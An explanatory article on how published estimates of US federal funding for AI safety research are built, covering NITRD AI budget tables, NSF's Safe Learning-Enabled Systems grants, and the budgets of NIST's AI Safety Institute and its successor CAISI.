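# Published estimates of United States federal funding for AI safety research

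## How federal money for AI research is budgeted and labelled

The United States government funds research on artificial intelligence (AI) through about twenty departments and agencies. Some of this is safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from failing, being compromised by attackers, or escaping their operators' control. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds safety research at universities, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does some of its own. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and its counterpart for the intelligence services, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), hire outside teams. No agency publishes a total, so every figure for federal spending on AI safety research is an estimate, and the estimates range from tens of millions of dollars up towards billions.

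Analysts have estimated federal funding for AI safety research in several ways. Some add up the budgets of programs with AI safety in their names, sometimes including NIST's safety institute. Others read a sample of grants, judge how many concern safety, and apply that share to an agency's whole AI budget. Still others search public award databases for keywords and total the results. For defense work, analysts usually go through budget documents program by program. All of these methods start from money that agencies have already budgeted and labelled for their own purposes.

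### From request to award

Federal research money passes through several stages, and a published figure may refer to any of them. The President sends Congress a request. Congress responds with an appropriation, a law that gives an agency money for a stated purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025) explains that research money typically comes through nine of the twelve regular appropriations bills, through supplemental bills, or through continuing resolutions, which are stopgap laws that keep agencies running at roughly the previous year's level. When an agency signs a grant or contract (the award), it makes an obligation, a legal commitment to pay. The payments, called outlays, follow over months or years. The federal fiscal year (FY) begins on 1 October and takes the name of the calendar year in which it ends.

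Congress usually appropriates money in large blocks. It gives NSF one main research account for nearly all the sciences the agency supports, and NSF then decides how much of that account goes to AI, based largely on the proposals it receives. Agency staff therefore work out the AI share of an appropriation after Congress has made it.

An invented example shows how much the stage matters. Suppose an agency signs a three-year, $900,000 grant in September 2024, the last month of FY2024, for work starting on 1 October. The university hires slowly and draws the money unevenly.

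| Way of counting | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | $900,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Award spread evenly over its life | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Payments | $0 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |

The agency's FY2025 spending on this project could correctly be reported as nothing, $300,000 or $200,000. Someone working from a press release might report $900,000. This confusion is easy to clear up for a single grant. It often persists for a program total, which is the money an agency announces for a program over its whole life, because the announcement may cover several years and the agency may never spend the full amount.

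### The official AI figure

The government does publish a total for AI research as a whole, through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across agencies under a 1991 law. Agencies report their figures to NITRD, and the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, publishes them as a supplement to the President's budget. NITRD traces the AI figures to a 2019 executive order that required agencies to account for AI research in a standard way. The program already sorted its spending by subject, and it added a category for AI.

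The total has two parts. Core AI is work mainly about AI, and agencies report it in the AI category. The AI crosscut is work that includes AI but is mainly about something else, and agencies report it in the other categories. NITRD's examples of core AI are general methods for machine vision, machine learning, chips optimized for neural networks, and cybersecurity problems specific to AI, such as an attacker's ability to exploit flaws in a system's goals. Its examples of the crosscut are research on robots, data management and general cybersecurity. An agency reports all its robotics spending under robotics, then separately reports how much of it supports AI. Core and crosscut can therefore be added together without double counting, but NITRD's overall budget already includes the crosscut, so adding it to that budget would count it twice.

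Secondary accounts commonly put federal AI research funding for FY2025 at about $3.3 billion. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* splits this into $1.954 billion of core AI and $1.361 billion of crosscut. These numbers match the tables in the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), which give a total of $3,316.1 million. That total is the amount President Biden requested before Congress had settled the year's appropriations.

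A later edition of the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May 2026, gives newer figures for FY2024 and FY2025 and a request for FY2026. The table compares the two editions, in millions of dollars.

| Year and basis | Edition | Core AI | AI crosscut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024, enacted | 2024 | 1,789.0 | 1,188.5 | 2,977.5 |
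| FY2025, request | 2024 | 1,954.5 | 1,361.6 | 3,316.1 |
| FY2024, actual | 2026 | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 |
| FY2025, estimated | 2026 | 2,357.4 | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 |
| FY2026, request | 2026 | 1,834.0 | 988.8 | 2,822.8 |

In the 2026 edition, "actual" figures are final budget authority, the power Congress has given an agency to commit money, and "estimated" figures are based on enacted appropriations. Neither counts obligations or payments, so dividing a sum of grants by one of these totals mixes two different measures.

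The best available estimate for FY2025 is therefore about $4.2 billion provided, against $3.3 billion requested. The $875 million difference is not a reliable measure of how much Congress added to the President's request, because the FY2024 figure rose by a similar amount between editions, from $3,013 million in the older one (including separately listed supplemental funds) to $3,911 million in the newer. The Council does not explain this increase, but changes in how agencies classify their spending probably account for much of it.

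In the 2024 edition, AI makes up 30.5 percent of National Institutes of Health (NIH) spending on large-scale data management in each of three years. In the 2026 edition, it makes up 40.3 percent in each of three years. These constant shares suggest that the AI figure comes from a fixed coefficient rather than a tally of projects. The new coefficient alone adds about $130 million to NIH's AI total for FY2024. The Food and Drug Administration's supplemental AI money also seems to have changed years, with $47.5 million and $4.9 million listed under FY2023 and FY2024 in the older edition but under FY2024 and FY2025 in the newer one. When safety spending is expressed as a share of federal AI research, the denominator can therefore differ by a quarter or more depending on the edition.

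By agency, the FY2025 estimate divides as follows, again in millions of dollars.

| Agency | Core AI | AI crosscut | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 289.2 | 975.7 | 1,264.9 | 30.2% |
| NSF | 549.4 | 340.7 | 890.1 | 21.2% |
| Department of Energy, with its nuclear security arm | 481.0 | 164.7 | 645.7 | 15.4% |
| Department of Defense, without DARPA | 429.9 | 100.7 | 530.6 | 12.7% |
| DARPA | 323.9 | 0 | 323.9 | 7.7% |
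| Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health | 0 | 158.2 | 158.2 | 3.8% |
| Department of Agriculture | 102.0 | 9.1 | 111.1 | 2.7% |
| NIST | 47.1 | 8.4 | 55.5 | 1.3% |
| All others | 134.9 | 76.4 | 211.3 | 5.0% |

The largest funder is a medical agency, with more than three-quarters of its AI money classified as crosscut. NSF has the most core AI funding. NIST, which housed the government's AI Safety Institute, has little more than one percent of the total. Requests and appropriations can differ widely. For FY2025, the President requested $84.8 million for core AI at NIST, but the later estimate is $47.1 million.

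The FY2026 request for AI research is about a third below the FY2025 estimate and 15 percent below the previous request, which is the like-for-like comparison. AI is a small part of the FY2026 request for all federal research and development, which the Congressional Research Service puts at about $181.4 billion. The Council warns that its FY2026 numbers may differ from final spending once Congress enacts full-year appropriations.

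These figures are also published late. The May 2026 supplement accompanies a budget that the President submitted in May 2025. By the time the supplement appeared, the White House had already published its proposals for the following year, which Buntz (2026) described in April in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a policy group that argues for more federal spending on AI, complained of the absence of "standardized, timely, and accurate reporting". It added that continuing resolutions make it even harder to track spending on individual programs.

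### Defense and classified work

NITRD's web page describes the AI series as a record of "nondefense" investments but lists offices of the Department of Defense among the funders. The label dates from the first edition, for FY2020, when NITRD left out the Department of Defense and DARPA because their investment levels "were not available". Federal Budget IQ (2019) gave the resulting nondefense request as $973.5 million and explained that defense agencies did not release the details of their AI budgets. The next year, NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* still gave a nondefense figure of $912 million for programs directly related to AI, while the White House separately announced $459 million at DARPA and $290 million at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

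The NITRD Budget Supplement included defense agencies in its AI funding tables by the FY2023 edition. The Computing Research Association (2022), which represents academic and industrial computing research, used that edition to list DARPA ($457 million) and the Department of Defense ($391 million) among the main funders of AI research in FY2022. GovWin IQ's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement*, an analysis for government contractors, tracks year-to-year changes in funding at both.

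The $3.3 billion request for FY2025 includes $676 million for unclassified defense research, about a fifth of the total. The nondefense request was $2,640 million. The old "nondefense" label still misleads people. In *Innovation Lightbulb*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) wrote that the government "invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defense AI R&D" in FY2025, which treats a request as money spent and counts defense work as civilian. The change in coverage also distorts the trend. A chart that rises from under $1 billion in FY2020 to over $4 billion in FY2025 includes DARPA and the armed services only in the later years.

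The NITRD budget figures exclude classified programs, as Federal Budget IQ notes. Two agencies relevant to AI security, IARPA and the National Security Agency, take part in NITRD but have no row in the budget tables. This affects estimates of safety funding. For example, the Council's 2024 supplement lists TrojAI, an IARPA and NIST project to detect hidden malicious behavior planted in AI systems by attackers, among its coordinated activities, but no row in the tables covers IARPA's share of the cost.

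### No line for safety

Neither core AI nor the crosscut has a subdivision for safety. In 2024 the National Science and Technology Council listed nine strategic priorities for AI research, including to "ensure the safety and security of AI systems", but gave no dollar figure for any of them. The nearest equivalent in the 2026 edition is a focus area called "security and resilience of AI systems", which includes research on making AI systems interpretable, controllable and steerable. It has no dollar figure either.

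Money for safety research appears in the 2024 edition, in the notes where agencies explain large budget changes, but it is nearly always combined with money for other work. The Department of Homeland Security requested a $16 million increase for AI security and assurance, software assurance, data security and privacy. It filed that sum under cybersecurity, so the money can reach the AI total only through the crosscut. The Department of Energy's $28.8 million increase in core AI was for trustworthy AI, privacy technology, computational science and graduate fellowships. DARPA's core AI request fell by $32.8 million as five programs finished, including one on robustness against deception, one on safe autonomous machines and one on giving computers common sense. The supplement provides no way to separate the safety portion of any of these sums.

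### Three labels for safety work

An estimator who wants that part has to decide what belongs in it. Three labels are in use, and they cover different ground.

Narrow AI safety means research aimed at severe risks from advanced AI, such as loss of control (a system pursuing ends that its operators did not intend and cannot stop) or catastrophic misuse (such as someone using AI to help make a biological weapon). One of the closer fits in the 2024 supplement is a $30 million increase that the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, requested for FY2025. The money was for computing infrastructure to support red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) on a wide range of leading AI systems. The areas of concern included critical infrastructure and physical security. A strict estimator might still hesitate to count the project, because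 it addresses dangerous uses more than loss of control and the money is for computing capacity.

Trustworthy AI is the broader federal label, and it includes safety. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, lists seven properties of a trustworthy system. The system should do its job accurately and consistently, avoid endangering people, withstand attacks and failures, protect privacy, keep harmful bias in check, produce results that people can understand, and be open enough that someone can answer for what it does. A typical project is the joint effort by the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy and NSF to build testbeds for secure and trustworthy AI and for privacy-protecting technologies.

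AI assurance is research on showing, by proof, testing or monitoring, that a system will behave as required. Defense agencies and engineers use the term most. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, one of the five that finished, was assurance research. It looked for ways to guarantee that vehicles and other machines relying on machine learning behave safely.

The labels overlap, so funding totals depend on which label is counted. For example, three grants of $500,000 each might fund a proof that doctored markings cannot fool a drone's vision system, an audit of a lending model for racial bias, and a study of whether a language model hides its aims from testers. An estimate of trustworthy AI funding would include all three, for a total of $1.5 million. An estimate using a narrow definition of AI safety would include the language-model study and probably nothing else, for a total of $500,000. An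 estimate of assurance funding would include the drone project and might also include the language-model study, because testing is a form of assurance.

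## Counts limited to programs named for AI safety

The simplest way to estimate federal spending on AI safety research is to add up the announced sums of the programs named for it. NSF has one, the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) grant program, which opened in 2023.

This method requires no judgment about individual grants, and anyone can check the result against a few public announcements. But it counts every grant in a safety program in full and omits the same research when NSF funds it through a general computer science program. The announced sum for SLES is also hard to turn into a yearly federal figure, because a private donor supplied part of the money and the grants run for several years.

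### What NSF asked for

NSF posted its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, on 27 February 2023. The call defined a learning-enabled system as one with machine-learning components embedded in it, such as a self-driving car or a tool that helps doctors make diagnoses. Developers usually test such systems on a fixed set of examples, and NSF argued that this gives limited assurance about how they will behave in unprecedented conditions. It wanted research leading to systems that stay safe in those conditions, with rigorous evidence that they do.

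Applicants had to define safety for their whole system in plain English and state the assumptions about its environment under which it would be safe. They also had to propose an at least partly automated method for measuring how fully the system had the safety properties they described, and a plan to validate that method. Larger projects had to include experiments on an actual system.

NSF took a broad view of safety that included robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare extreme events, safe behavior in unfamiliar settings and reliability when people make mistakes. Some of its text came closer to narrow AI safety. NSF wanted to prevent failures such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", and it welcomed methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models to find unexpected behavior.

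NSF excluded projects that made systems safer only as a side effect of making them more accurate. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so work like the TrojAI project fell outside the program.

NSF planned to award $20 million, split evenly between FY2023 and FY2024, through about nine grants a year. In each round, it would fund up to five Foundation projects, at up to $800,000 each over three years, and up to four Synergy projects, at up to $1.5 million each over four years. Nine grants at those maximums total $10 million.

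Open Philanthropy, which makes grants in several fields including AI risk, was a partner in the program, as was Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Their staff could observe the review process and read unattributed reviews, but NSF made the award decisions and barred both organizations' employees from taking part in any proposal.

### The awards

NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October 2023, a month into FY2024. They totaled $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million per project. Both the total and the number of projects were slightly higher than planned.

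Most of the projects NSF listed concern machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team proposed a supervisor that monitors robots and intervenes when they are about to do something unsafe. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to stress-test self-driving software with rare but realistic scenarios. Researchers at Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley worked on power systems. Several other teams worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on ways to keep the system within safe limits as it learns.

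Two of the 11 projects focused on generative AI. Harvard researchers sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. A team from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois planned to develop algorithms to check the safety of AI systems that generate sequences. If those two grants were average in size, they account for about $2 million of the $10.9 million.

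This emphasis on machines fits the program's origins. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), the need for safe operation in robotics and autonomous control prompted SLES.

The second round, with a deadline of 16 January 2024, is harder to total because the amounts have to come from university announcements and individual award records. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reported in September 2024 that the University of Illinois received $800,000 for a project on measuring and certifying the safety of large language models. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* records an award of $1,499,417 from 30 August 2024, just under the $1.5 million maximum. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*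 reported $400,000 for the university's part of a joint project with Cornell.

Those three sums come to $2.7 million. Cornell's part of the joint project would bring the total to about $3.1 million if it matches Georgia Tech's. Purdue also received a grant for testing and repairing self-driving software, but *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*, a record on CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems, gives no amount. Peng, Shi and Yang's *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle* describes another SLES project on self-driving cars, which is not among the first 11 and so probably belongs to the second round too.

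The known amounts cover about a third of the planned $10 million, so an estimate for the whole round has to rely on the plan. If NSF kept to its $20 million total for the program, the second round came to about $9.1 million. If it spent the full $10 million, the program reached $20.9 million.

When universities collaborate on a project, NSF can give each one its own award number. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* (Xiang, 2025) lists one number for Augusta University and another for its partner on the same project, the University of Nebraska-Lincoln. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* (Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2025) likewise lists a separate number for Cornell's award in its joint project with Georgia Tech. Adding up all the records gives the right amount of money but too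 many projects, while taking only one record per project leaves out some of the money.

The Augusta and Nebraska project also seems to appear a third time, because a later NSF award, number 2612141, has the same description. A researcher may have changed universities, and NSF may have moved the unspent money to a new award. If so, adding the new award to the original amounts would count some of the money twice.

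### After the program closed

NSF planned SLES for two fiscal years and has since archived it. The program page, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, lists no successor. Many SLES projects continue into 2026 or 2027. Grant holders met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025 for a workshop on the science of safe AI.

NSF has continued to fund similar research through general programs. In 2025 it awarded Cornell $594,753 over three years for *Controlling Generative Models*, a project that its researchers expect to advance AI safety. The grant came from Robust Intelligence, a long-running program that funds many kinds of AI research. A count limited to named programs omits this grant, even though its subject is arguably closer to narrow AI safety than most of the SLES projects are. Such a count would also show NSF's new commitments to safety research falling from about $10 million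 in FY2024 to zero in FY2025, although the only certain change is that one program ended.

### Turning $20 million into a yearly figure

Some of the $20 million may not be federal money. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to support SLES, which NSF was to pass on to researchers. NSF did not break down the $20 million by funder, but it described that sum as the total to be invested in proposals, which suggests that it included the grant. If so, the federal contribution was $15 million. If the $5 million was additional, the federal contribution was $20 million and the program totaled $25 million.

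Award data can omit the donor's contribution. In Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, the project description credits a partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy, but the funding entry attributes all $270,913 to NSF. A total based on such entries would count all of the money as federal.

An estimate must also assign the money to a year. The table, in millions of dollars, shows four ways to date the same $20 million. It assumes that NSF signed $10 million of grants in each of FY2023 and FY2024, that each round pays for three years of work starting the following October, and that the donor supplied a quarter of the money.

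| Way of counting | FY2023 | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All money, in the year of signing | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Federal money, in the year of signing | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All money, spread over the grants | 0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Federal money, spread over the grants | 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Estimates of FY2024 funding range from $2.5 million to $10 million, even though all four rows cover the same grants and use the same definition of safety.

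The grants do not fit neatly into single fiscal years. The Augusta grant runs from December 2023 to November 2026, and Synergy projects can last four years. NSF may also have signed some or all of the first-round grants after 30 September 2023. If it signed all of them after that date, both rounds belong to FY2024, making the total about $20 million for that year and zero for FY2023. The second-round grants to Georgia Tech and Purdue came from a program budgeted for FY2024 but pay for work from the first day of FY2025 to the last day of FY2027.

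Estimates that combine government and philanthropic funding can also count the donor's money twice. Open Philanthropy lists its $5 million grant to NSF under its work on risks from advanced AI, so adding that grant to NSF's full $20 million gives $25 million for a $20 million program. An estimator can avoid this by crediting the money either to the organization that supplied it ($15 million to NSF and $5 million to Open Philanthropy) or to the organization that chose the projects (all $20 million to NSF). Either rule gives the correct total if the estimator applies it to every funder.

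### McAleese's tally

SLES is the only government program in Stephen McAleese's table of 2024 AI safety funding in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. McAleese published the overview in July 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, and updated it in January 2025. He wrote it mainly to help people find funding for AI safety work, and he drew on philanthropic funders' grant databases.

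He counts only research that aims to reduce risks from advanced AI, including existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. He leaves out work on the labor market, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation.

| Source | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13.2 |
| NSF, through SLES | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 |
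| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.0 |
| AI Safety Fund | 3.0 |
| Manifund | 1.5 |
| Other | 1.0 |
| Total | 111.2 |

NSF's share of the total is 9 percent. McAleese notes that $5 million of the program's $20 million came from Open Philanthropy, but the NSF row does not subtract it. If the donation were divided evenly between the two years, the federal part of that row would be $7.5 million. The table may also count the donation twice, depending on when Open Philanthropy recorded its grant. If it recorded the full $5 million in 2023, the overlap with Open Philanthropy's row falls in that year and does not affect the 2024 total. The overlap could be at most $5 million, less than 5 percent of the total, so the donation matters much more for an estimate of government spending than for McAleese's overall figure.

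The NSF row also fits his definition poorly. McAleese understood the program to cover adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a system), anomaly detection, interpretability and "maybe deceptive alignment", in which a system only appears to share its developers' goals. But NSF had excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, and most of the first-round grants went to work on robots, vehicles and other control systems. Applying his definition to each project would probably give a total much lower than $10 million.

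The table also leaves out some federal money that might meet his definition, since it has no row for the AI Safety Institute or for university safety research funded by other federal grant programs. McAleese estimates the cost of university research separately, using a simple model. His lower bound of $220,000 a year covers only academics connected to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind several funders in the table. His upper bound of $64 million includes other academics whose work contributes to safety. His conservative guess is about $1 million a year. He thinks most of the academic groups he lists get their money from philanthropies such as Open Philanthropy, which his table already includes. Adding the $1 million to the SLES money gave him $11 million for 2023.

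The upper bound is nearly 300 times the lower one, and McAleese says universities' contribution is hard to estimate because so much depends on what one measures. He also mentions the opposite argument, that universities do so much research on transparency, robustness and safe reinforcement learning that their contribution could be large even after a steep discount for work only indirectly relevant to advanced AI. The upper bound would add about as much to the 2024 total as Open Philanthropy's row, and more than any other row.

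In an earlier table posted in the overview's comments, a reader put NSF at $5 million for 2024 without explaining the figure. The reader may have subtracted Open Philanthropy's whole $5 million donation from a single year's $10 million, which would be right only if NSF had used all of the donation that year. The reader's total was $189 million, compared with McAleese's later $111.2 million. Some of the difference comes from sources that the later table omits, including $30 million for research at AI companies and $20 million for a British government taskforce. Much of the rest comes from a forecast of $30 million for the Future of Life Institute, which McAleese later estimated at $5 million.

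### The "less than $0.1 billion" claim

The LessWrong post *Why does the US spend less than $0.1 billion/year on AI alignment/safety?* gives a much-simplified figure. Its anonymous author wanted experts to sign a public statement contrasting that amount with the roughly $800 billion a year the United States spends on its military. Readers argued in the replies about whether more money would produce useful research and whether the comparison would persuade politicians.

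The author did not show how the figure was calculated. The reference list includes two works on AI safety funding or institutions. One, McAleese's overview, gives no federal total. Its 2024 total of $111.2 million, slightly above $0.1 billion, covers mostly private funders, and the only federal figure in its 2024 table is the $10 million for SLES. The other is an October 2024 TechCrunch article by Kyle Wiggers, *The US AI Safety Institute stands on shaky ground*. The institute was a single office at NIST, so its budget would be one item in a federal total.

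The claim that the government spends less than $0.1 billion on AI safety is still well supported for programs named for AI safety. NIST's entire core AI research for FY2025, most of which is not about severe risks, came to an estimated $47.1 million, and adding a year of SLES at its announced rate brings the total to about $57 million. The claim is much less secure if "safety" also covers trustworthy AI or defense research on AI assurance. McAleese deliberately excluded most of that work, so his overview cannot show that spending on it is below $0.1 billion.

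The comparison with military spending would hold even if the safety figure were much too low. Military spending is about 8,000 times the $0.1 billion figure for safety research, and it would still be about 800 times as large if the true figure were $1 billion.

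## Counting the NIST AI Safety Institute and its successor

McAleese's table has no row for the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at NIST, although the institute's annual budget was about as large as SLES's annual funding. The Biden administration set up the institute in November 2023 to carry out duties that an executive order on AI had given the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

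Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in FY2024 and up to $10 million for its successor, CAISI, in FY2026. People cite figures as high as $65 million, usually from a budget request or the budget of a larger unit.

### The first $10 million

The first funding request for the institute came from the Senate, because the President's FY2024 budget came out months before the institute existed. In January 2024, Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young asked appropriators for $10 million to establish it, according to Akin's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024).

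Congress agreed in March. Ripon Advance, a political news site, reported $10 million in initial funding. Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million*, a reposted news article, quotes Schumer's wording as "up to $10 million". Under that wording, NIST could have spent less without breaking any instruction from Congress.

NIST also had less money overall. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025) shows that funding for NIST's laboratory programs fell from $890.5 million in FY2023 to $857.2 million in FY2024. The institute's $10 million therefore came out of that account, leaving less for other NIST work. An estimate of safety funding can still count the full $10 million, but the institute did not increase total federal research funding by that amount.

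The institute had another source of money that year. In *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, Nihill and Alder reported in July 2024 that the Departments of Energy and Commerce would receive a combined $13.8 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to agencies' technology. The institute's share was less than $13.8 million, but it could have been a large addition to a $10 million budget, and a count of appropriations alone would omit it.

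### The FY2025 request

For FY2025, the White House asked for $65 million for the Department of Commerce to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI", including to establish the institute. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) cites that figure and $50 million for the institute. WTTL, a trade newsletter, also gave $50 million for the institute but put the Commerce figure at $76 million. The $50 million is part of the Commerce total, so adding the two would count it twice.

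Public Knowledge (2025), an advocacy group, cites a third number from NIST's submission to Congress, an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. That increase was for NIST as a whole. If the institute was to receive $50 million, either a little of it would have come from NIST's existing funds or the $50 million was rounded.

In April 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced a letter from more than 80 organizations urging Congress to fund NIST's AI request in full. Congress instead passed a full-year continuing resolution in March 2025, extending the FY2024 arrangements through September. The institute's funding ceiling stayed at $10 million, a fifth of the request.

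Szakal told NIST's advisers in June 2025 that the agency planned to put $10.0 million of its existing research funding into AI that year. He listed research, testing methods, technical guidance and standards as uses for the money, and did not mention the institute or CAISI. Someone who saw only his slide could conclude that NIST spent just $10 million on AI.

Based on the official AI figures, however, Szakal's $10.0 million was probably an addition to about $37 million of older AI work. The President requested $84.8 million for core AI at NIST, including a $47.7 million increase, which leaves $37.1 million for existing work. Adding the $10.0 million gives $47.1 million, exactly the later NITRD estimate for FY2025.

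### What Congress provided for FY2026

Congress rejected President Trump's FY2026 proposal to cut NIST's total funding from $1,157 million to $832 million. The FY2026 act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST's research account $1,249.2 million, including $405.3 million for projects that members of Congress chose. The act's paragraph on this account specifies no amount for AI or for CAISI.

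Those sums are in the explanatory statement that accompanied the act. Section 4 of the act gives the statement the same effect on the allocation of money as a statement from a House-Senate conference committee, so NIST has to take it seriously. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the passages that provide "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's continuing AI research and measurement work and direct "up to $10,000,000" to expanding that work through CAISI.

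The $55 million is thus a minimum for all of NIST's AI work, and the $10 million is a maximum for CAISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations read the statement the same way when they wrote to House appropriators. Cummings (2026) wrongly attributed the whole $55 million to CAISI in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on a vendor's blog.

The $10 million does not come on top of the $55 million, since NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the agency's entire AI budget for FY2026 at $56.0 million.

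Some secondary reports also give a Senate figure of $6 million for CAISI. If the Senate did propose that amount, the final statement replaced it.

NIST puts CAISI's existing budget at $11 million, slightly above the $10 million ceiling in the statement. NIST's total for AI is also $1 million above the $55 million minimum, so it may have added $1 million to CAISI from elsewhere in its research account. The submission does not explain either difference. CAISI's FY2026 funding is $10 million when counting what Congress directed to it, or $11 million when counting what NIST budgeted.

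### The FY2027 request

For FY2027, the Trump administration requested $73.0 million for AI at NIST. The entire $16.1 million program increase would go to CAISI, raising its funding from $11 million to $27 million.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million instead. It measures the increase from the FY2026 appropriation of $56.0 million, while the submission measures it from a base that NIST had already raised by $0.9 million for inflation. The slides therefore show a $17.0 million increase for the same $73.0 million request and assign all of it to CAISI.

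By June 2026 the House had drafted its version of the bill, which provided $725.4 million for NIST's laboratory programs, close to the $729.2 million requested. Gates and Szakal did not report the House bill's amount for CAISI. The Senate had not yet produced a version.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. It puts CAISI's current operating budget at $15 million, although it signed the letter that gave a figure of $10 million. The $15 million figure may include money left over from earlier years or drawn from other parts of the government.

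### What NIST spent

NIST's submission combines obligations for all its AI work, so it does not show how much the institute or CAISI spent. In FY2025 NIST had $51.0 million for AI and obligated $38.2 million. The agency had lost about 420 employees by May 2025, which probably explains some of the gap. Its AI program had 81 positions that year but only the equivalent of 67 full-time staff.

If the institute and CAISI had obligated money at the same rate as the rest of the program, they would have obligated about $7.5 million of their $10 million. That is only a guess, because a new office might have spent much faster or slower.

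Congress lets NIST carry over unspent research appropriations without a deadline, and for FY2026 the agency expected to obligate $70.0 million for AI, although its appropriation was $56.0 million. NIST's AI appropriation grew by 10 percent between FY2025 and FY2026, while its AI obligations would grow by 83 percent. The FY2026 figure is uncertain because Gates and Szakal showed that NIST's spending plan was still under review within the executive branch in June, with less than four months of the fiscal year left.

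The table sets out the known figures for each year.

| Year | Requested | Provided | Obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | $10 million, by four senators | Up to $10 million | No separate figure known |
| FY2025 | $50 million for AISI, within $65 million for Commerce | Up to $10 million, under the continuing resolution | $38.2 million for all NIST AI work |
| FY2026 | No separate figure known | Up to $10 million for CAISI, within at least $55 million for NIST's AI work | $70.0 million expected for all NIST AI work |
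| FY2027 | $27 million for CAISI, within $73.0 million for NIST's AI work | Undecided in June 2026 | None yet |

### Two advocacy tallies

Two policy groups used the institute's budget to argue that the United States spends too little on AI safety. Their comparisons with other countries depend heavily on how they treat multi-year funding.

After the President released the FY2025 request, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published *Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, in which Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues chose three items they thought would affect the responsible development of advanced AI: the $65 million for Commerce, $223 million for the office that enforces export controls, and $455 million for AI and energy security at the Department of Energy. They did not add these up. Most of the $743 million total would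 pay for things like catching chip smugglers and expanding the Department of Energy's computing, so it is not a measure of safety research funding.

Kraprayoon and colleagues also wrote that Britain had initially funded its own institute at £100 million ($126 million), more than ten times the American amount. However, the British figure is an initial commitment with no stated duration, while the American figure is a ceiling for a single year. If the British money was meant to last two years, it came to $63 million a year, about six times the American figure. If it was meant to last four years, the annual amount was about three times the American figure.

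The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (September 2024) compared funding for the US institute with funding for those of Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore. The group took each institute's announced total from the International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, converted it into dollars and divided it by the number of years the money was supposed to last. The United States came last in total funding, and the group called its annual funding "middling at best".

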